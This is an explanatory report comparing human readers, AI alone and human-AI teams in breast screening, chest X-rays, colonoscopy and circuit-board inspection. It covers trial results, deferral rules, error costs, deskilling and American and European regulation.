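| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote of unassisted radiologists | 68.0% | – |
| Majority vote of assisted radiologists | 73.3% | 75.0% |

In Study 1, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 judgements and switched to its answer in only 37. They chose these switches well, since 29 of the 37 were right. But they kept their own answer in the other 144 cases and were right in only 64 of them. Always following the AI would have given 109 correct answers in the 181 disagreements, compared with their 93.

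The feedback did not close the gap. On the 50 scans that appeared in both studies, assisted accuracy was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, while the AI scored 70.0%. Study 2 changed both the feedback and when the AI's answer appeared, so their separate effects are unknown.

On average, the radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after Study 1 and 2.1 after Study 2. A radiologist who learns that an AI is right 69% of the time may reasonably think it a poor tool, even if their own score is 63%. Radiologists also cannot tell from feedback about overall accuracy which of the AI's answers to doubt.

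The overrides in Study 2 show where the radiologists lost ground.

| AI's answer | Overruled | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 of 384 | 46 false alarms cleared | 26 cancers dismissed |
| No cancer | 101 of 416 | 15 missed cancers found | 86 false alarms added |

The radiologists corrected 15 of the AI's 32 missed cancers (47%) and 46 of its 160 false alarms (29%). Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the radiologists were better at catching false alarms than misses. The radiologists' overrides were right more often when the AI had indicated cancer (64%) than when it had not (15%), but the AI had also made five times as many false alarms as misses.

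Chen and colleagues suggest that the shortfall is partly due to caution, because radiologists prefer to send suspicious cases for biopsy. This could justify some of the 86 additional false alarms, but it cannot explain why the radiologists dismissed 26 cancers that the AI had found, more than the 15 they found that the AI had missed. Altogether, the assisted radiologists missed 43 cancers and the AI alone would have missed 32, so they did worse than the AI on both kinds of error.

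### Is it fair to pool several readers?

Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' answers by vote, using stated confidence to break ties. In Study 1, the assisted radiologists' vote was right on 55 of the 75 scans, and the AI was right on 52. The vote produced one more correct cancer detection and two fewer false alarms than the AI. In Study 2, the vote was right on 75 of 100 scans, and the AI was right on 76.

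Chen and colleagues report the group vote's lead over the AI in Study 1 as statistically significant, but their method overstates the certainty of the result. Their random samples of 400 judgements give a confidence interval of 65% to 74% for the AI's accuracy, but the AI judged only 75 different scans, which give an interval of about 58% to 79%. Even if the vote had corrected three of the AI's errors and introduced none, a simple test would give a one-sided P value of 0.125. The lead also disappeared in Study 2, so the Study 1 result is weak evidence that a group of assisted experts beats the AI.

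The vote did improve on the individual radiologists in both studies. Pooling probably helps because an override stands only if about half of the group or more agrees with it. If one radiologist wrongly overrules the AI and the other seven accept its answer, the vote cancels the mistake. Voting therefore improves the choice of which AI outputs to overrule, which feedback about overall accuracy failed to do.

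Majority voting works less well when the readers make the same mistakes. If eight people who are each right 66% of the time made unrelated errors, their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time. In Study 1, the assisted radiologists' majority vote was right 73% of the time. They had looked at the same scans and seen the same AI output, so they made many of the same errors.

Comparing the radiologists' vote with a single algorithm is a reasonable way to test whether the group has information that the AI lacks. It does not show that one assisted radiologist would beat the AI, and a hospital could also pool several algorithms. Comparing the votes with and without assistance is a fairer way to measure what the AI contributes, and assistance raised the vote's accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%.

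The comparison also leaves out reading time. At a median of 145 seconds per assisted reading, eight radiologists would together spend about 19 minutes on each scan. Breast screening programmes in several countries already use two readers, so a pair would be a more realistic test. In the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, assisted pairs had about the same balanced accuracy as the AI alone.

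## Does dividing the cases work better than assisting every decision?

Dividing the cases between people and AI can work better than having the AI assist every decision, if the AI's confidence shows where it is reliable. People can't overrule a correct AI output on a case they never judge. One way to divide the cases is for the AI to decide those it is confident about and people to decide the rest. Another is for the AI to replace one of the two radiologists who independently read each mammogram in many breast screening programmes.

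The clearest evidence that dividing the cases works better than assisting every decision comes from an experiment on fact-checking. The large mammography trials compare two radiologists working without AI to workflows that include it. They can show that dividing the cases finds as many cancers with less work, but not that it works better than giving every radiologist the AI's output.

### Setting a deferral rule

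A deferral rule determines which cases go to a person. For the highest accuracy, as Nalisnick and colleagues explain, a case should go to the person whenever the person's chance of being right on it is higher than the AI's. A factory could set such a rule in four steps:

1. Collect boards with known answers that played no part in training the classifier, and have inspectors judge them without seeing its output.
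2. Sort the boards into bands by the classifier's confidence, and count how often the classifier is right in each band.
3. Count how often the inspectors are right in the same bands. Their overall average is not enough, because boards that confuse the classifier may confuse people too.
4. Assign each band to whichever is right more often, and check the combined score on new boards.

An invented example shows the result for 1,000 boards.

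| Classifier's confidence | Boards | Classifier right | Inspector right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 700 | 686 | 630 | Classifier |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 176 | 170 | Classifier |
| Below 80% | 100 | 62 | 78 | Inspector |
| Total | 1,000 | 924 | 878 | |

The classifier is more accurate overall than the inspector, at 92.4% against 87.8%. Under the rule, the two together get 686 + 176 + 78 = 940 boards right, or 94.0%, and the inspector judges 100 boards instead of 1,000. The whole gain over the classifier alone comes from the lowest band, where the inspector gets 16 more boards right. If the inspector were only as accurate as the classifier on those boards, the rule would save work but add no accuracy.

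The rule also fails if the classifier is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong, which was nearly true of the AI on Xu and colleagues' mixed question set. If a missed defect costs more than a false rejection, the factory has to compare expected costs instead of accuracy. This usually means setting two thresholds, a strict one for passing a board unchecked and a separate one for rejecting it unchecked.

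Dividing the cases is harder when people know things the AI does not, such as the patient's history, because a rule that assigns cases using only the image cannot identify those where that knowledge helps. Nalisnick and colleagues show that as the person's expertise grows, the rule needs more detail about where the person or the AI does better, and that no rule can be fully accurate if the person relies on information the AI lacks.

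### A simulation with German mammograms

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a rule with two thresholds. The AI cleared exams that scored below the lower threshold and marked those above the upper one as suspicious. The radiologist's decision counted for the exams in between. In the main setting, 97% of cancers in a separate validation set scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of healthy exams scored below the upper one.

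The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 healthy exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. The researchers weighted the exams to match the mix in ordinary screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Divided, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
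| Divided, more exams cleared | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Divided, more exams flagged | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the divided system in its main setting was better than either. This was possible because the AI did better than the radiologists on the exams it was confident about, where its AUC was 0.982. The last two rows show the effect of changing the thresholds. Clearing more exams saves more reading but finds slightly fewer cancers than the radiologist alone.

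These figures come from a retrospective simulation in which no radiologist worked under the rule. Leibig and colleagues combined the AI's scores with decisions that radiologists had made earlier, while reading every exam. They included only cancers found at screening, so sensitivity here is measured only against cancers that double reading found, not those that both readers missed. Vara, a Berlin company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

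The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, but in the intended product they still make the final decision. The product fills in a normal report for exams the AI would clear, and warns radiologists if they judge an exam normal when the AI rates it clearly suspicious. In both cases, they can overrule a correct output or accept a wrong one.

### Replacing a reader in Stockholm

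When an AI replaces the second reader, the remaining radiologist judges the mammogram without seeing the AI's output, so neither influences the other. Other radiologists then decide the cases that either one flagged.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) studied this arrangement prospectively in 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists decided by consensus discussion whether to recall the woman for further tests. The researchers could then work out what the outcome would have been with each combination of readers.

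| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams sent to consensus | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Recalled women with cancer | 15% | 17% | 29% | 16% |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI increased cancer detection by 4% and reduced recalls by 4%. It halved the number of initial readings by radiologists but added 868 consensus discussions. Dembrower and colleagues calculate that for every 100,000 women screened, radiologists would do 100,000 fewer readings and hold about 1,560 more discussions. Using the AI alongside both radiologists found the most cancers, but it saved no readings and sent nearly 50% more exams to consensus.

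The "AI alone" column reports about as many cancers detected as with two radiologists, and 47% fewer recalls. It describes a division of cases in which the AI could clear an exam but only people could order a recall. The AI cleared 94% of the exams, and radiologists then dismissed 2,301 of the 3,162 it had flagged. If the hospital had recalled every woman the AI flagged, it would have recalled almost twice as many women as the two radiologists did.

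The consensus radiologists also knew whether their colleagues had flagged the same exam, which they would not know if the AI were the only first reader. This may have helped them dismiss false alarms, but it may also have made them too quick to dismiss a cancer that only the AI had spotted. Dembrower and colleagues think the study underestimates the AI for this reason. In a later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged their mammogram than if a radiologist had.

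A British simulation found a larger gain in detection but a smaller reduction in workload. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI in the records of 115,973 women. Cancer detection rose by about 18% at sites where a panel reviews every proposed recall. Human readings before the panel fell by 46%, but panel readings rose by 60%, so total reading time fell by only 32%.

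*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, by Yesil (2026), describes a prospective test of the same arrangement with 700,000 women at 30 British sites. A more cautious option is to keep both human readers and use the AI to catch what they miss. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed an exam if the ordinary readers had decided against a recall but the AI then flagged it. This extra review can find more cancers, but it adds work.

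### What happened to the women whose exams fewer people read

The Stockholm study could not show how many cancers were missed by every reader, because only women with a suspicious result had further tests. Counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, helps estimate that number.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's output, so the trial cannot separate the effect of dividing the cases from the effect of assisting the readers.

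*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that interval cancers did not become much more common with AI, but it did not establish whether they became rarer.

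Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Based on these rates, screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Later screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused illness. Patients therefore probably benefit less than the rise in detection suggests.

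A Spanish trial went further by having the AI declare low-risk exams normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists with AI support read the others. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the results for 31,301 women. Compared with standard double reading, this approach found one more cancer and recalled seven more women per 1,000, or about six additional false alarms for each additional cancer. Detection and recall rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

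Researchers in the Spanish trial applied both strategies in parallel, so two radiologists also read the exams that the AI had cleared, according to the abstract reproduced in Cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*. This let them measure what autonomous clearing would have done without making anyone depend on it.

The next table compares each workflow with standard double reading. The detection and workload figures for MASAI come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

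| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls or false alarms | Radiologists' readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm: one radiologist and AI | +4% | 4% fewer recalls | 50% fewer first readings |
| Stockholm: AI, then consensus | −2% | 47% fewer recalls | no first readings |
| MASAI: one or two assisted radiologists | +29% | same specificity | 44% fewer |
| Spain: none or two assisted radiologists | +15% | 15% more recalls | 64% fewer |

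The work savings are large in every row, but the effects on detection and recall vary. The differences between rows may be due to the thresholds and local screening programmes as much as to the workflows.

ChestLink is a product with European certification that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to Bagci's *Beyond autonomy* (2026), it reports 36.4% of normal X-rays on its own, with 99.9% sensitivity. He cites a 2023 paper that estimated the clinical impact of such a system, so these figures can't be taken as results from routine use.

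### A direct comparison of assistance and delegation

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested both approaches on the same task. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with or without a probability from GPT-4o. The participants could search the web, but the AI could not.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers compared how often people and the AI were right at each probability level. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI would have been right half the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying the AI's answer. The deferral rule used those two numbers as its thresholds.

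Unlike the four-step method, this approach measures how accurate people are after they see the AI's output. Someone who judges a case poorly alone may judge it well with the AI's help, so a rule based on unassisted accuracy can automate too many cases.

The second stage tested the resulting policies on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People assisted on every statement | 72.3% |
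| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its output | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people scored about 2.5 points higher than assisting people on every statement, and about 1.5 points higher than the AI alone. Once the AI had decided the statements where its confidence was high, showing people its output on the rest made no significant difference. The division also cut the average human time per statement by more than half. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probabilities with people's assisted judgements reached only 75.3%, so the simple division achieved nearly all the available gain.

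Dividing the cases helps less when the AI is better. The researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best rule would still send some statements to people, but its advantage over full automation would be negligible.

Human judgement may add less in imaging, where people can't use a search engine to check uncertain cases. Still, the working-paper version of the Collab-CXR study of radiologists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), reached a similar conclusion. It found that unless radiologists weigh the AI's evidence correctly, the best policy is to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

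### The argument for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that working paper, and the physician Eric Topol built a wider proposal on this finding in a 2025 editorial, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in the RSNA article. He and Topol think neither full assistance nor full automation is the best option on current evidence.

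Rajpurkar and Topol suggest three models for sharing work between radiologists and AI. In the first, the AI prepares material such as the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist makes the diagnosis and the AI drafts the report. Only the third divides the cases, giving some to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and they expect hospitals to switch between the models according to the situation.

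Bagci argues instead that AI systems should be teammates and clinicians should keep their judgement and accountability. Yet he accepts autonomous AI for low-risk, high-volume tasks such as reporting normal chest X-rays, so the two sides disagree mainly about difficult cases. He also cites a study in which skilled clinicians became much less accurate with AI support because they gave up correct judgements when the AI disagreed. Separate roles would avoid this problem, so the study supports the other side.

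### What changes after the cases are divided

A rule for dividing cases that is based on how people perform today may be wrong once it is in force, because it changes the cases they see. In the Spanish trial, radiologists would have read about a third of the exams, which contained about 20 cancers per 1,000 instead of 7. At that rate, they would probably miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. The effect depends on which exams the rule removes. Leibig and colleagues also took the most suspicious exams away from the radiologist, so the share of cancers in the remaining exams stayed about the same.

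The cases left to people can also be harder. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right on about 64% of the statements left to them, compared with 69% of all statements. So a hospital should measure its radiologists' accuracy again after dividing the cases, and tell them how common disease is among the exams they now receive.

The AI's confidence can also be unreliable on unfamiliar images. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. It flagged 11% to 12% of exams, while the human first readers flagged 4% to 5%. The researchers reset the thresholds after about two weeks, but at one of the two screening services the AI still flagged 10%.

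If the AI clears exams alone, a rise in missed disease is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms. Many false alarms are easy to notice, but the first sign of missed disease may be a patient who returns with symptoms. The chest X-ray network whose sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell below 1% at Stanford would have cleared almost every patient with that condition. If it had only assisted, a radiologist would at least have looked at the image.

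Small spot checks can easily fail to show that an AI is missing more cancers. If 600 of 100,000 women have cancer and the AI clears 63,000 exams, including 3% of the cancers, it misses 18 cancers, or one in 3,500 cleared exams. A radiologist who rechecked 1,000 of the cleared exams at random would have about a 75% chance of finding no cancers. If the AI's misses tripled, that chance would still be about 42%, even if the radiologist recognised every cancer. A programme would need much larger samples or would have to wait for interval cancers.

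Radiologists who rarely see normal exams may also lose their sense of how much healthy breasts vary. Dembrower and colleagues list radiologist training among the open questions about AI-only reading, along with medical responsibility and public acceptance. If people never judge the cases that the AI decides, nobody learns whether people would now do better than the AI on those cases, and the deferral rule goes out of date. Sending a small random share of all cases to people, regardless of the AI's confidence, would make it possible to keep comparing the two.

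### Rechecking part of a production line

A factory can divide the work by having people recheck only the boards that the classifier rejects, only those it passes, or only those close to the threshold. The Siemens experiment did not test these arrangements, but its results allow a rough estimate for the first two, assuming that workers with heatmaps would judge each board as they did when they inspected all 200.

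| | Boards checked by a worker | Defects caught, of 28 | Sound boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 26 | 3 |
| Worker checks everything | 200 | 26 | 1 |
| Worker rechecks rejected boards | 29 | 24 | 0 |
| Worker rechecks passed boards | 171 | 28 | 4 |

Rechecking only the boards the AI rejected would save the most work and remove nearly all the false rejections. But it would let about two more defects through than the AI alone, because workers dismissed some correct alarms and would no longer see the boards the AI passed, where they had made up for those mistakes by catching defects it missed. Rechecking only the passed boards would catch nearly every defect but save little work.

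The better choice depends on how much an escaped defect costs. If it costs far more than a discarded board, the factory should not let one worker overturn a clear alarm. It could automatically scrap or repair boards that set off a clear alarm and have workers recheck only those that score just above or below the alarm threshold.

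## What should a factory or hospital do when the algorithm alone scores higher?

When the algorithm alone scores higher than the team, a factory or hospital should work out which errors cause the difference, and how serious they are, before it changes who decides. A factory can let the algorithm decide alone if that costs least, as long as people keep checking samples of its work. A hospital has less freedom, because the law may require a clinician's review and because patients suffer most of the harm from mistakes. In either setting, changing the threshold, improving the display or dividing the cases between people and the algorithm may close the gap without removing anyone.

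### What each result justifies

An organisation has good reason to keep a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone, provided the gain is worth the labour. Khosravi and Huo turn this condition into a test. The organisation sets a minimum gain over each alternative and keeps the team only if the lower confidence bound for each gain is above its minimum. A factory could set the minimum gain over the AI at the level that covers the inspectors' wages. Passing the test doesn't show that the team would pass with the next version of the classifier or on a different product.

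In all six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, the human-AI team scored higher than the person alone but lower than the AI alone. Such a result justifies using the AI if the only alternative is people working alone, but it doesn't show that people improve the AI's decisions. It also doesn't justify removing people straight away, because they may be catching the more serious errors while adding minor ones.

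If the team scores below the unassisted person, the organisation should stop showing people the AI's output until someone finds out why. The only reason to keep showing it would be that the team works much faster. The algorithm may still be good. If radiologists are right in 85% of cases alone and 83% with an AI that is right in 88% on its own, the problem lies in how they work together, and the hospital could try having the radiologists and the AI read separately.

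A team that fails Khosravi and Huo's test does not necessarily perform worse than the AI. With few cases, the confidence interval may be too wide to show which performs better.

### What the errors cost on 10,000 boards

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 boards, 100 of them defective, and everyone makes errors at the rates Senoner and colleagues measured at Siemens. At about five seconds per board, inspecting all 10,000 takes about 14 hours.

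| Who decides | Missed defects | Sound boards rejected | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 173 | none |
| Workers with heatmaps check every board | 7 | 40 | 13.6 hours |
| Workers with only the score check every board | 18 | 475 | 13.9 hours |
| Workers with heatmaps recheck the 266 boards the AI rejects | 14 | up to 9 | 22 minutes |
| Workers with heatmaps recheck the 9,734 boards the AI passes | up to 1 | 210 | 13.2 hours |

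The last two rows assume that workers would judge each board as they did when they inspected all of them.

Workers who see only the score miss more defects than the AI alone, reject more sound boards and take 14 hours, so the AI alone is the better choice whatever errors and labour cost. Workers with heatmaps miss as many defects as the AI but save 133 sound boards from rejection, which takes about six minutes of labour per board saved. At $40 an hour, their inspection pays for itself if wrongly rejecting a board costs more than about $4.

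The next table gives the total cost of errors and labour for four invented sets of prices, again with labour at $40 an hour.

| Missed defect | False rejection | AI alone | Check every board | Recheck rejected boards | Recheck passed boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1 | $520 | $930 | $720 | $790 |
| $50 | $10 | $2,080 | $1,290 | $800 | $2,680 |
| $200 | $10 | $3,130 | $2,340 | $2,900 | $2,830 |
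| $500 | $10 | $5,230 | $4,440 | $7,100 | $3,130 |

The cheapest option is different in each row. Using the AI alone is cheapest when boards are worth little and missed defects do limited harm. When sound boards are worth more, rechecking the AI's rejections is cheapest, because 22 minutes of work removes nearly all the false rejections and the savings outweigh the harm from seven additional missed defects. Once a missed defect costs $200, checking every board is cheapest. At $500, the cheapest option is to accept the AI's rejections and search the boards it passes.

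These results depend on error rates from an experiment in which 14% of the boards were defective. Senoner and colleagues accept that this is more than workers normally see, but think it hardly affected their comparison of heatmaps with scores, because both groups judged the same images. That argument does not extend to a comparison with the algorithm, because people become less inclined to suspect a defect when defects are rare, while the algorithm's threshold stays fixed. In the third row, four more missed defects would eliminate the workers' advantage over the AI alone.

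The change would also affect the two rechecking options differently. About one in three of the boards the AI rejects would be defective, a higher share than in the experiment, so workers might dismiss fewer correct alarms than the table's figures assume. Only about one in 1,400 of the boards the AI passes would be defective. Workers would probably miss many defects that rare, which makes "up to 1" the least reliable figure in the table. A factory should run a trial at its normal defect rate before relying on any of these numbers.

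A hospital can make the same comparison using missed diseases, unnecessary follow-up tests and reading time. The prices will be harder to set, because a delayed diagnosis harms the patient far more than it costs the hospital.

### Reasons to keep a person who lowers the score

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people overrule good AI systems because they underestimate them, trust human judgement more, and feel that whoever is responsible for a decision should contribute to it. The article still argues against removing people, partly because that would limit performance to the AI's level and give up the chance of a team that outperforms both the AI and the person working alone.

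This is a weak reason to keep a team that scores lower than the AI today, since matching the AI would be an improvement. It justifies more experiments with a few inspectors, but not having a whole shift overrule correct outputs in the meantime.

A better reason is that a test score measures accuracy only under the conditions of the test. Senoner and colleagues note that dust or changed lighting can cause wrong predictions however accurate the AI is. A new supplier's component may also fail in a way the classifier misses. An inspector's lapse usually affects one board, whereas a dirty lens affects every board until someone notices. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London raises the same concern about medicine in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, saying that an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a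 massive scale.

The factory example shows how much this protection might be worth. At the first row's prices, full automation saves about $410 per 10,000 boards compared with checking every board. If a camera fault made the classifier miss half of all defects, the extra missed defects would cost about $2,150 per 10,000 boards. Even if workers caught all of those extra defects, checking every board would save money only if such faults affected more than about one batch in five.

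But an inspector could notice a fault like this without judging every board. Examining a random 500 of the boards the AI passed, without seeing its output, would take about 40 minutes. If the classifier is working normally, there is only about a 5% chance that the sample contains two or more defects. With the camera fault, the chance is about 70%, and a second sample would raise the chance of catching the fault to over 90%. These figures assume the inspector recognises every defect. Planting a few boards with known defects in the sample would test that.

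When a radiologist signs each report, the patient knows whom to ask about a mistake. That accountability is harder to preserve if radiologists review only a sample of cases. But blaming radiologists for errors they have little chance of catching is a poor arrangement, and it is worse if their review adds errors. A hospital could instead make a named clinician responsible for setting the AI's threshold, monitoring the AI and switching it off.

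Some patients may refuse a result that no doctor has reviewed. A hospital can offer a doctor's reading on request, but it should tell these patients if that reading is more likely to be wrong than the algorithm's.

Human oversight can also be a formality. Tucker notes that an expert who wrongly overrules the AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer. Almog's freelancers, by contrast, felt pressure to follow the AI less when an evaluator could see how often they followed it. A reviewer who approves everything adds labour but no protection, yet the organisation can still claim that a human made the decision. The organisation can test whether reviewers are really checking by mixing in cases that the AI is known to get wrong and counting how many they correct.

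### Does working with AI erode skill?

People who rely on an AI may become worse at working without it. This matters if the AI fails and for any later comparison with unassisted people. The direct evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced an AI in late 2021 and then used it in some colonoscopies but not in others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% after, a fall of 6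 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall may have other causes. Patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how often they had sedation. The analysis adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could explain the result. He also doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.

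A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
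|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Their later score of 36.3% does not show that they had learned from it, because the difference from their first score almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Some of these doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase, and one performed only 14.

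The trial does not rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors, because its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

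Neither study tested radiologists or factory inspectors. Still, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire points out that a cyberattack or computer failure could suddenly make the AI unavailable, which is a good reason for caution. Full automation makes this worse, because people who no longer inspect anything get no practice. A factory can stop the line until the classifier works again, but an emergency department can't stop treating patients. Having staff judge random samples without the AI would help here too, because it would keep some of them in practice while also monitoring the algorithm.

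### What American and European rules require

In the United States, makers of some detection aids must show that the software improves its users' performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) sets out this binding requirement for software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules on X-rays or tooth decay. The rule also requires test sets with enough cases from important patient groups. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, manufacturers must also describe how they measured standalone performance.

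The FDA's guidance consists mostly of recommendations. For a reader study, the agency recommends that clinicians judge cases with and without the software, with at least four weeks between sessions if they see the same cases twice. It generally regards unaided reading as the most relevant comparison. It also recommends that manufacturers report sensitivity and specificity as well as a measure based on the ROC curve. The FDA allows test sets with extra diseased cases but warns that they will probably change how readers perform.

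A companion document, FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), recommends that every submission include a test of the software alone. This test can sometimes replace a new reader study. For example, if a new version finds more abnormalities than the old one on the same test set, without more false alarms and with its marks in similar places, the manufacturer may not need to show that readers also do better with the new version.

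Under these rules, an aid should help its users perform better than they would without it, and it can do that even if they still score below the software alone. But an American hospital can't treat the software's higher score as permission to let it read alone. The FDA suggests a label warning users not to rely solely on the output and to review all the images themselves. Neither document covers software that identifies normal scans so that no clinician has to read them, and the FDA tells makers of such software to ask which requirements apply.

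The FDA has also rejected a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It suggested that manufacturers instead use change control plans, in which they agree on future updates with the agency in advance. Its reasons for rejecting the petition, given in a letter of 1 April 2026, included variable performance and the limits of monitoring products after launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

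Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical products, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every output, and it sets no minimum accuracy for the person and the AI together. A hospital might therefore comply without a doctor reading every scan, if medical law permits that. A program that only sorts circuit boards is probably not high-risk under the Act.

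These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which generally includes medical devices.

In-Mind mentions the Act as one reason overseers feel they should contribute something. If a hospital takes the duty to mean that doctors should sometimes overrule the AI, it may lower accuracy without making anyone safer.

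### Measuring all three conditions after launch

After launch, a factory or hospital that stores the AI's original scores can apply the decision threshold to them to work out what the AI would have decided alone. To learn what people would have decided alone, it has to have them make fresh judgements without the AI's help.

Khosravi and Huo propose a way to choose which cases to repeat, or replay, when there isn't enough money to repeat them all:

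1. Run a small pilot in which every case has three results: the team's, the person's alone and the AI's alone.
2. Use the pilot to predict the two missing results for new cases, and to estimate which comparison will be harder to settle.
3. Give each new case one probability of a human-only replay and another of an AI-only replay. Record both before anyone sees the missing results.
4. Draw the replays at random with those probabilities, and use the results to correct the predictions.
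5. Conclude that the team beats both alternatives only if it passes the test for each of them.

Suppose assisted radiologists are right on 900 of 1,000 X-rays. From the pilot, the hospital predicts that unassisted radiologists would be right on 800. It picks 200 of the X-rays at random for an unassisted reading and expects 160 correct readings, but the radiologists get 140 right. Each sampled X-ray represents five, so the shortfall of 20 becomes 100 across all 1,000 X-rays, and the hospital lowers its estimate from 800 to 700. The AI is therefore helping by about 20 percentage points, twice as much as the hospital predicted.

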